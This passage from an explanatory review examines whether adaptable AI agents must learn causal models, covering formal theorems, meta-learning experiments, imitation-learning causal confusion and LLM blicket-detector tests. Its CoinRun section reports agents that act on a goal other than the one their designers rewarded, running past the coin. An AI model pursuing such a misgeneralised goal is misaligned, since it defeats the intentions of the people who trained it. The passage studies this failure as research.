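Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to decisions that affect the environment, because the first assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) presents an algorithm for this case. Their example is a self-driving car, whose choice of lane affects the traffic it then faces.

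In the worked example, an agent chooses 0 or 1, and the arithmetic is consistent with a reward of 1 when the choice matches a hidden variable Y. The choice also affects a variable X, which may affect Y. The observer sets X to 0, which cuts the arrow from the choice to X, and then applies the same switching method as before. The agent switches from 0 to 1 when the probability that Y is forced to be 1 reaches 2/7. At that point (5/7) × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7. When the observer sets X to 1 instead, P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1, so X affects Y.

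The algorithm requires an optimal agent, and Ceriscioli and Mohan only sketch the proof that it works. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and the algorithm does not estimate the probabilities of those variables. This gap is important in reinforcement learning, where those variables are the effects of the agent's own actions.

A small example shows why this gap is hard to close. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing X correctly, and its guess may influence X. Consider two possible worlds:

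- In the first, the guess has no influence. X is 0 with probability 0.7, so a guess of 0 is right 70% of the time and a guess of 1 is right 30% of the time.
- In the second, each guess makes itself more likely to come true. A guess of 0 is right 90% of the time and a guess of 1 is right 50% of the time.

In both worlds, guessing 0 is better by 0.4. Setting X from outside removes any influence the guess has on it, and flipping X makes guessing 1 better by 0.4 in both worlds. Under any mixture of these interventions, the advantage of one guess over the other is therefore the same in both worlds, so an optimal agent behaves identically in them. An agent can therefore be perfectly robust in a task of this kind even though nobody could tell from its policy whether its guess affects X.

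Ceriscioli and Mohan also consider several agents in one environment. They fix the policies of all but one, treat the decisions of the agents with fixed policies as ordinary variables, and apply the algorithm to the remaining agent. They conclude that one robust agent is enough to recover the complete causal model and find the best policies for all the others. This conclusion also requires the probabilities that the algorithm leaves out.

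### Reaching many goals in one environment

The effects of an agent's own actions are easier to recover if it has to produce them repeatedly. Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The agent sees the whole state, the number of states is finite, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

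Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof again uses a switching point. The robot's green button starts a motor 80% of the time. We let the robot choose between two goals for 100 presses of the button, either that the motor starts at most r times or that it starts more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the motor starts, so the best it can do is choose the more likely goal. That is "more than r" when r is below 80 and "at most r" from 80 upwards. An observer who sees the robot switch at 80 can infer that the button works about 80% of the time.

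With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. If the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.5, the error is still at most 0.08. The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. When P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the error could be nearly 0.005, which is almost five times P, so the agent need not have learned much about such events.

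To test the method, Richens and colleagues used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much data it had, so the theorem provided no guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n. At least in a small environment, the theorem's conditions are stricter than they need to be.

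This theorem recovers only a transition model, so a robot could reach every goal involving the motor and the light even if the machine's wiring could not be inferred from the robot's policy. The wiring would matter only if someone altered the machine, for example by removing the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

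### Average performance and hidden states

The theorem about goals requires a minimum performance on every goal and a policy without randomness. Nayebi drops both conditions. The agent bets on how often a transition will occur in n attempts, much as the robot did with the motor. It may choose at random, and only its *average* regret over these bets, δ̄, has to be small. The average error of the recovered transition probabilities is then at most

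t/√n + δ̄/c, plus a term proportional to 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

A bet is easy if the better side wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ, where γ is between 0 and 1/2, and difficult otherwise. Choosing the wrong side of an easy bet causes a regret of at least c, so an agent with low average regret cannot do it often. The first term of the bound accounts for the difficult bets, which are close to coin flips.

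With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. For n = 100, the two leading terms are 0.173 and 0.075, which sum to about 0.25. For n = 10,000, they are 0.017 and 0.075, which sum to about 0.09. Longer tests shrink only the first term. Choosing the best γ for each n lowers the sums slightly, to 0.24 and 0.085.

These bounds are weak because most transition probabilities are small. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Estimating every transition probability as zero would therefore give an average error of only 0.05, which is better than either bound guarantees. An agent that always bet on "at most k occurrences", whatever k was, would also have an average regret of about 0.05 when n is large. It would meet the condition without knowing anything about the environment, like the controller that never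 opens the window. The theorem is informative only if the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

Nayebi's theorems about hidden states concern what an agent must remember. To guard against constant policies, Nayebi assumes that confident bets go each way often enough. Suppose a robot faces a closed drawer that looks the same whether someone has put a tool in or taken one out. If the robot saw someone put a tool in, it will find one there with probability 0.75, and if it saw someone take one out, with probability 0.25. A robot whose memory does not distinguish the two cases has to bet the same way in both. If the cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, whereas the best possible agent wins three quarters, so it loses a third of the achievable success. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore remember what it saw.

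Bets at even odds show only whether the agent considers a result more likely than not. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet every time. To recover the probabilities, we can let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and repeat this for different values of λ. With K evenly spaced values, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the average regret on these choices. For K = 10 and a regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

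This procedure recovers predictions about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions, but not the hidden causes. If two hidden mechanisms produce the same observations whatever the agent does, no bet on observations can distinguish them. Nayebi mentions other extensions from 2026, including one by Harwood and colleagues that recovers models in fully observed environments.

### How much the conditions demand

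No known agent copes with every shift that Theorem 1 requires. A binary variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1), so ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, not counting mixtures. Extracting the model would also be laborious, because an observer would have to find a switching point for each variable at every setting of the other nine, or 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 in total.

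The result depends on the mixtures. In the example with X and Y, the probability that X = 1 is 0.2 normally, 0.1 after do(Y = 0) and 0.4 after do(Y = 1). All three are below 1/2, so the agent abstains each time. Flipping X raises all three above 1/2, so the agent then bets each time. An agent could therefore respond perfectly to every unmixed intervention without knowing that Y affects X. Knowing this changes its decision only when a mixture brings the probability that X = 1 close to 1/2.

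Mixtures are not unusual in practice, since a drug that cures 30% of patients is one. But an agent that meets only a few kinds of mixture needs only the causal knowledge relevant to those. Richens and Everitt accept that the required set of shifts is large, and expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have learned some of the causal model. That is plausible, but the theorems do not establish how much of the model it would have learned. They do imply that an agent whose policies are incompatible with a sufficiently strong arrow will do badly under some shift, though it might never meet that shift.

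A related objection is that the theorems assume their conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention obviously knows about interventions. The reply is that the agent only identifies the best decision, and it is not obvious that one can infer from these decisions how the hidden variables affect one another.

An optimal choice shows only which option is better, not by how much, unless the agent has to respond to a quantity that the observer can adjust. This quantity is the share of forced cases in the bet on X, the number of starts in the test with the motor, and the chance of winning in the choice with the lottery. Short-sighted agents seem to be a counterexample because they have no such quantity to respond to, so a policy that is optimal for every goal in the next step doesn't reveal the transition probabilities. The agent that bets on X also makes only one decision,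 but its policy determines a probability because the observer can adjust the share of forced cases.

### What no amount of training can provide

The theorems also limit what an agent can learn from a given set of data. A program might learn from passive records to guess the state of the lamp from the meter. If someone then tells it that they have forced the meter to read "lit", the best guess is "dark" on the true graph but "lit" on the reversed one. The records fit both graphs, so no learning method can guarantee good guesses after this intervention without further data or assumptions.

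Richens and Everitt describe this as an ordinary prediction problem that contains a causal discovery problem. Even unlabelled data from changed environments can help. If someone alters how often the lamp is on and the meter readings change too, the lamp must affect the meter, and the program can learn this from the readings alone. Researchers already know many cases in which data cannot determine a causal graph, and the theorems imply that no training method can guarantee robust behaviour in those cases. This holds however an agent stores what it has learned.

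### Encoded in the policy or represented inside

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who knows the variables, the utility and the agent's response to every shift could calculate the model. The agent itself need not perform this calculation or contain anything that corresponds to the graph.

For example, the agent that bets on X might store three numbers, 0.375, 0.444 and 0.167, and start betting when q exceeds the one that applies. We can work out from these numbers that Y makes X more likely and that Y = 1 a third of the time. But if someone offered the agent a bet on Y, its table of switching points wouldn't specify an action. Theorem 3 shows that the causal model is enough to find the best policy for a new utility, but an agent can use the model this way only if it can extract the model from its own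 policy.

Richens and colleagues explicitly claim only that the policy encodes a model. They do not claim that the agent plans with it, or say what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly, in which case its policy would reveal less about the model than a study of its internal workings would.

Their result is still stronger than older theorems that ascribe beliefs to an agent based on its choices. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility according to some set of beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues note that one could ascribe beliefs and a utility even to an agent that acts completely at random. But the model extracted from a competent agent must match the real environment to within the stated error.

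Limited memory gives some reason to expect an agent to store an explicit causal model. With ten binary variables, a table of switching points needs 5,120 numbers. If each variable has three direct causes, the causal model needs 10 × 2³ = 80 probabilities. An agent with little memory would therefore do better to store the model and calculate its decisions from it. This argument depends on the agent's memory and training, neither of which appears in the theorems about shifts or goals.

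Nayebi proves a related result for agents with no more memory than they need. If two such agents face the same tests and their regret approaches zero, their memories must draw the same distinctions between histories, though they may label them differently. The shared distinctions are only those that change a confident bet in one of the tests. If no test involves predicting what happens when someone removes the bulb, both agents can have minimal memories and perfect scores without representing how the machine is wired.

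## What agents trained without causal machinery have learned

The theorems establish what a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned, but not whether ordinary training produces such agents. Since 2019, researchers have tested neural networks built without a causal graph or a rule for handling interventions. Some learned to experiment on unfamiliar causal systems and use the results. Others did well throughout training but failed when the position of a coin in their environment was changed.

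### Trial and error over many small graphs

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related problems until it can learn a new one quickly. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used ordinary model-free reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, in this way. Each episode had a new causal graph with five variables. Each variable's value was the sum of its direct causes, each multiplied by 1 or −1, plus a little noise. One variable was always hidden and could act as a confounder.

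An episode went as follows:

1. Four times, the agent picked a visible variable and saw the values of all four visible variables.
2. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one.
3. The agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward.

Random choices earn −1.25 on average, and an agent that only avoids the variable at −5 earns 0. To earn more, the agent has to work out which variables the intervention raises. After training, Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested the agent on 408 new graphs, none of which matched a training graph even after relabelling.

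In the first experiment, the agent saw no interventions during the first four steps. When it picked a variable, it was shown a sample in which that variable happened to equal 5. The researchers compared it with a baseline that uses the exact correlations but treats the final intervention as an observation. Suppose A has no causes, A causes B with a weight of 1, and both have the same amount of noise. When the environment sets B to −5, the baseline predicts that A is about −2.5, because a low B is normally a sign of a low A, but A actually stays near 0. The trained agent earned more than the baseline, but only when the variable set to −5 had a direct cause in the graph. If a variable has no direct cause, observing it at −5 and setting it to −5 lead to the same predictions about the other variables.

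In the second experiment, picking a variable set it to 5. Averaged over all graphs, the agent did barely better than the one in the first experiment (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better when the hidden variable confounded the variable at −5 with another one.

The third experiment reused the noise from the previous step, so the agent had to judge which variable would have been highest in that case if the intervention had been different. This agent earned more reward than one facing fresh noise, but only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest. In all three experiments, agents that chose their own variables did better than agents that picked at random.

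The gains appeared only in the cases where causal reasoning should help, which is good evidence that the network did more than exploit correlations. But its training supplied a lot of causal knowledge. Every arrow ran from a lower-numbered variable to a higher-numbered one, so the network only had to work out whether an arrow was there, not which way it pointed. Noise was always added to the causes, so the ambiguity between the two coin models could not arise. The rewards came from real interventions even in the first experiment, and in the third they came from exact counterfactuals, which only a simulator can provide. Over millions of episodes, the agent therefore received answers from the upper levels of Pearl's hierarchy rather than working them out from the lower ones.

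### Actions that nobody has labelled as interventions

Each action in that task set exactly one variable, but a robot acts by moving, and it has to learn which movements intervene on a switch. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (Lansdell, 2020) applied the same training method to this problem.

In a preliminary task, three lights formed either a chain or a fork. In the chain, light 1 turned on light 2 a step later, and light 2 turned on light 3 a step after that. In the fork, light 1 turned on light 2 after one step and light 3 after two. The two arrangements usually looked the same, but if something other than light 1 turned on light 2, light 3 followed only in the chain. The agent had to identify the arrangement from blurred images. It learned this within a few thousand trials if it caused the disturbances itself or saw a signal marking them. When the disturbances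 were unmarked, it needed about fifty thousand.

The main task was an escape room on a 5 × 5 grid with three buttons, only one of which opened the door. For 20 steps, the agent watched a white block bounce around and occasionally press a button. It then controlled a grey block for 10 steps, too few to try each button in turn. After about 200,000 trials, it usually went to the correct button and then to the door. It was not imitating the white block, which moved at random and, unlike the grey block, could move diagonally.

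This looks like the step that Gopnik's two-year-olds failed to take when a toy car moved by itself. But the white block turned red whenever it touched the working button, and every trial had the same form, so the network could have learned to go wherever the block had turned red. It could have done this without learning the general idea that its own movements and those of other things can both be interventions on the same button. Lansdell also notes that the task did not test whether the agent could pick out separate objects and manipulate them one at a time.

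### Learning to experiment by imitation

Both these agents learned from rewards for their own choices. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a network only to predict what an expert would do next in recorded episodes. Each episode had a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable once, observed the effects, and then chose the intervention that would raise a given target the most.

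None of the training graphs had a path from D to E. In the test, the network chose its own actions on graphs in which E depended mainly on D, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had been followed by the highest value of E, could have earned some of this reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with four such rules, two of them based on correlations. The choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than any of the rules. In a version with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered, the network also experimented on the right five when it had never seen that combination in training.

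An imitator that acts can fall into the delusion described earlier, in which it treats its own press of a switch as evidence that the switch works. This network probably avoided the delusion because the expert began each episode knowing no more than the imitator. The expert's first interventions followed a routine that revealed nothing about the graph, and its later choice depended on results that the imitator could also see.

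The network learned passively, but its data recorded someone else's interventions, so they were not purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to reading a scientific paper, where the results still come from experiments even though the reader didn't run them. Their result is therefore consistent with the proofs that observational data leave causal questions open. But it undermines the argument, often made by critics of language models, that a system trained on passive data is limited to learning correlations.

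A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined which object earned a reward, and the agent could alter objects to find out which feature it was. Agents learned to do this far more readily if they also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the relevant feature was shape. In another test, the rewarded object in training was always unusual in all three features, so agents could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

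Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, each depending on one of two features. Chinchilla could then solve episodes that depended on a third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. All these tasks involved few variables and few possible experiments, and the researchers expect active training to give more robust results.

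### An imitator that copies the brake light

An agent that learns by imitation can perform worse when it has more information. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, the driver brakes three times for two seconds each, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is correct on 594 of the 600 frames, or 99%. On the road, a network following this rule would never begin to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

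Besides the brake light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues ran real experiments in which they gave imitators the expert's previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. These imitators either needed many more demonstrations than ones without the extra information or never performed as well. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but scored fewer points when it played.

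de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that had the same pattern. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not. When the two drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs and ignore the rest. They then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this took only tens of episodes, and the subset they kept left out the previous action. The method needs inputs that correspond to separate variables, and it worked less well when they mixed the inputs together.

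*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden confounder of the brake and the light, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze data to reduce the confusion. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, changes the recordings by having each demonstrator act at random with probability σ and follow its usual policy otherwise. Ghosh reports that errors in the recovered causal graph fell steadily as σ rose. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better, but only because both improved with σ. Given the same data, a model without a graph predicted equally well, although a graph helped when the model received only part of the state.

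### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

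The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents reached it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and its agent then found coins anywhere. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued to learn on levels with moved coins also came to pursue the coin, though it received no rewards on those levels.

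Features other than position can also mislead an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze, rewarding it for reaching a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with the training data, which didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

### Two explanations for the same data

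The brake light and the coin involve different kinds of learning, but the problem is the same. In CoinRun, "the coin gives the reward" and "the end of the level gives the reward" predict every training reward equally well, so playing more training levels doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Which rule it learns depends on its network and training method.

In the driving example, only 1% of the recorded frames distinguish the hypotheses, and training to reduce the average error gives those frames little weight. Testing on more recordings doesn't help because they have the same pattern.

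| Training | Explanations that fit | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | The driver brakes for the pedestrian, or because the light is on | Turn on the light by hand and see whether the driver brakes |
| CoinRun | The coin gives the reward, or the end of the level does | Move the coin |
| Maze with a yellow line | Lines give the reward, or yellow things do | Offer a red line and a yellow gem |

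All the tests in the last column are interventions. The imitator could not intervene because it learned from recordings. The CoinRun agent acted for itself and nothing confounded its actions, so its experience was a reliable guide to what those actions did in the training levels. But it could not move the coin. A first-person learner can distinguish two possible causes only if its own actions, or variation in its surroundings, make one occur without the other.

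The successful agents had no such gap in their data. Dasgupta and colleagues drew a new graph in every episode, so an agent could not keep earning high rewards by relying on a fixed association between two variables. Lampinen and colleagues did leave out one path, from D to E, but the network could discover it by experimenting during the test. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed after training, and its training had never rewarded it for checking what the coin did.

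### Language-model agents that look for causes

Psychologists test causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The learner must work out which objects matter and whether any one of them is enough (a disjunctive rule) or all must be present together (a conjunctive rule). *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) gave a four-object version to adults and six language models. It called the objects "nexioms" so that the name would not reveal the task. Participants chose their own tests and decided when to stop.

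Two of the four objects were nexioms. The table shows how often each participant identified both the exact objects and the rule.

| | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
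| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The conjunctive rule is harder because testing objects one at a time reveals so little. If a learner starts that way under the disjunctive rule, two of the objects each light the machine, and the learner solves the puzzle in four tests. Under the conjunctive rule, no single object lights it, and the learner then has to try the six pairs until one works, for an average total of 7.5 tests. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in its successful conjunctive trials, and successful adults averaged 11.2.

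Samiei and colleagues stress that the models lag behind the best human explorers. But they selected those six people for each rule because they had answered perfectly, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, while DeepSeek Chat's one success in 24 is about what it would get by guessing among the 32 possible answers. The 24 trials are six arrangements repeated four times with the models' randomness set to zero, so they provide less evidence than 24 different arrangements would. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models may score higher.

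Some of the human participants watched a recording of another participant's tests, so they had the same evidence. Under the conjunctive rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. In a causal model, the same interventions provide the same information whoever chose them, so the difference must come from how people use that information.

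Easy versions of the task no longer distinguish between language-model agents. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved every run of the baseline conditions, so the benchmark adds harder ones with five objects and a limit of 75 steps. Success on such puzzles is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than success on Dasgupta's held-out graphs, because blicket detectors have been in the psychology literature since 2000 and a language model's training data may include many descriptions of how to solve them.

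An agent also has to remember correctly what its experiments showed. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) found that a prompt about causality did not stop a language-model agent from storing contaminated readings. Agents that used the same language model but checked its proposals against the observed transition before updating their memory did better. The paper attributes this to how the agents updated their memory, not to the quality of the model's explanations.

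### Causal emergence inside the agent

Some researchers use "causal" for a property of the agent's own activity. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) measured causal emergence, which is roughly how much about a system's future can be predicted from the whole but not from its parts.

For example, two bits might change at random but always stay equal or always stay different. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next step, but together they predict whether the next two bits will be equal. The pair therefore carries one bit of information about the future that neither bit carries alone. (The study's estimate relies on correlations between pairs of variables and would miss this extreme case.) The calculation uses only the two bits.

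Pigozzi and Levin trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to a survival game similar to Minecraft, with two learning algorithms, two network designs and ten runs of each combination. They applied the measure to 64 numbers in a hidden layer of each agent's network and scored, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether emergence changed in the direction associated with higher reward. Over the long run, the score was between 0.86 and 1.00 in three tasks, 0.35 and 0.49 in two others, and −0.95 in the survival game. From one step to the next, it was about zero in all six.

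Emergence in the first fifth of training also predicted the final reward better than any one of five standard measures of network activity, such as entropy. The five measures combined did better than emergence in four of the six tasks. Adding emergence to them improved the predictions in three tasks and made no difference in the others.

An agent could score highly on this measure with a completely wrong model of its environment, because the measure does not compare the hidden layer with the environment. Measuring causal emergence in the CoinRun agents, for example, would not have shown whether they had connected the coin with the reward. The finding is also correlational, as Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge. A simulated robot that has learned to walk repeats the same stride, and this regularity alone could change how predictable its internal activity is. Testing whether emergence helps agents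 learn would require changing it and seeing whether learning improves, which Pigozzi and Levin propose as future work.

### Behaviour, probes and alterations

Behaviour is enough to refute a claim about what an agent has learned. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agents had not learned to pursue it. Behaviour can also support a claim by ruling out other explanations, as when Lampinen and colleagues compared their network with four simpler rules. But behaviour does not show how an agent stores a causal model, even when the tests are varied enough to determine which model its policy encodes. The rewards that Dasgupta and colleagues compared therefore do not show whether their network represents the causal graph explicitly.

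One way to study what a network has learned is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from the network's internal activity. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* trains a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The model receives a record of interventions, followed by a question about a direct effect or a delay. The probe trains on twelve families of problems and is tested on six others, with the names of actions and states shuffled so that they can't reveal the answer. The controls include a classifier that sees only the wording of the question and the model's own preference between "yes" and "no". Without such controls, a probe might succeed by solving the problem itself or by relying on the wording.

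Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the agent may not use it. The CoinRun agents, for example, had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. From these estimates, one would expect the agent to stop at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there.

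A researcher has to alter a piece of information to find out whether an agent uses it. Suppose a probe finds the part of the hidden state in Dasgupta's network that records whether X₂ affects X₃ with a weight of 1 or −1. After the agent has finished experimenting, a researcher could switch the record from 1 to −1. If the environment then sets X₂ to −5, an agent that relies on this record should expect X₃ to be 5 instead of −5, and should choose X₃. If its choice stays the same, the probe has found information that the agent doesn't use for this choice. Switching the record is an intervention in the same sense as do(X = x), and it depends on the same assumption of modularity. If the switch also disturbs what the network has recorded about other arrows, a different choice would not show that this record was responsible.

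## What built-in causal structure does for generalisation and control

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin because it had always been at the end of the level during training. A designer can try to prevent such mistakes by building causal structure into the agent, for example by putting a causal graph in its world model, rewarding it for finding things it can influence, or having it plan for possible changes in the environment. These additions rest on assumptions, and an agent without built-in structure might do as well with more data.

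### Reusing what has not changed

Much of this work assumes that mechanisms are modular and that an intervention usually alters only a few of them, as Alimisis and Diou (2025) set out in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*.

The factored model with 20 on-off variables needs 160 probabilities per action, 8 for each variable. If somebody oils the hinges of one door, only the mechanism for that door changes, so the robot has to re-estimate 8 probabilities per action and can keep the other 152. A *dense* model, which predicts each variable from the action and all the variables together, does not separate these mechanisms, so training it on the oiled door may spoil its predictions about the rest of the room.

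The same reasoning applies to new combinations of interventions. A robot that has set each of the 20 variables on its own can combine the mechanisms it has learned to predict what happens when it sets two at once. There are 190 such pairs, so this could save a lot of practice.

The argument fails if a shift changes many mechanisms at once. A frost might thicken the grease in the hinges, weaken the robot's battery and fog its camera. If the model includes temperature, one variable has changed and every mechanism still holds, but if it omits temperature, three mechanisms have changed. Whether a shift is sparse therefore depends on the choice of variables. Variables that mix several causes, such as the sum and difference of two blocks' positions, make a small change look like a large one.

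Even a correct graph does not determine what a mechanism does outside the range of the data. A robot that has only pushed doors gently may have learned that a door's motion depends on the push and still mispredict the effect of a hard push. The graph may also omit an influence that rarely mattered in training, and the model then cannot account for that influence when it becomes important.

### Pruning a transition model

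Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, describe a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model uses the clock and door B to predict door A, so its prediction for door A can go wrong when the clock shows a time that never came up in training. Causal dynamics learning removes such dependencies:

1. The robot collects records of states, actions and next states.
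2. For each variable j, a neural network learns to predict j's next value from the action and the whole state. It also learns to do so with one state variable i hidden.
3. The method averages log [P(next j | action, whole state) / P(next j | action, state without i)] over the records. This average is the conditional mutual information between i and the next j. It measures how much i improves the prediction when everything else is known.
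4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the graph gets an arrow from i to j. A similar test finds the arrows from the action.
5. The method then sorts the variables into three groups: those the action can change, directly or indirectly (the doors); those it cannot change but that affect its results (an obstacle that may block a door); and the rest (the clock).
6. The robot drops the last group, learns the reward for its task and plans with the smaller model.

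With 20 variables, the method trains only 20 networks because it hides variables inside each one. Training a separate network for each pair would require 400.

The threshold can remove real causes that rarely matter. Suppose a door opens when pushed unless it is locked, and it is locked 1% of the time. Hiding the lock from the network then raises the average in step 3 by about 0.056 per push, using natural logarithms. If the robot pushes the door in one time step out of ten, the average increase over all time steps is only 0.0056. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used thresholds between 0.002 and 0.02 for this test, depending on the environment. The test would keep the lock at the lowest of these thresholds but remove it at the highest.

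The method also assumes that the robot observes the whole state, that no variable affects another within the same time step, and that no variable duplicates the information in others. A state that lists both an arm's joint angles and its hand position breaks the last assumption. If the network can infer either from the other, hiding one makes no difference, so the test could remove both even when the arm moves the door.

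Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemistry task and a tabletop robot. The method's predictions were about as accurate in unseen states as in familiar ones, while the accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the complex environments.

An older approach, bisimulation, keeps only variables that affect the reward. A robot that learned to open door A this way would have dropped door B from its model, so it could not reuse the model to open door B. Causal dynamics learning keeps both doors but drops the clock, so the robot could not learn a task that rewards opening door A only at 1 pm. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the opposite problem, that causal dynamics learning can keep too many variables, since many tasks need only one or a few of those an agent can control. Its method also learns which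 variables affect the reward and keeps a smaller set for each task.

### Predictors that work in every environment

Invariant prediction is a method for finding causes by comparing environments. If a set of variables includes all the direct causes of an outcome, and the outcome's mechanism is the same in every environment, the probability of the outcome given those variables should also be the same in every environment. A merely correlated variable usually predicts well in some environments and badly in others.

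Suppose a robot pushes doors in two buildings. An unlocked door opens 95% of the time and a locked one never does. In the first building, half the doors are unlocked, and the green sign above the door is lit for 90% of the unlocked doors and 10% of the locked ones. In the second, 80% of the doors are unlocked, and the signs are lit at random.

| What the robot uses to predict | Chance of opening, building 1 | Chance of opening, building 2 | Same in both? |
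|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.475 | 0.76 | No |
| The sign is lit | 0.855 | 0.76 | No |
| The door is unlocked | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| The door is unlocked and the sign is lit | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |

The method tests every set of variables, keeps the sets that pass, and accepts as causes only the variables that appear in all of those sets. Here, the lock is the only variable it accepts.

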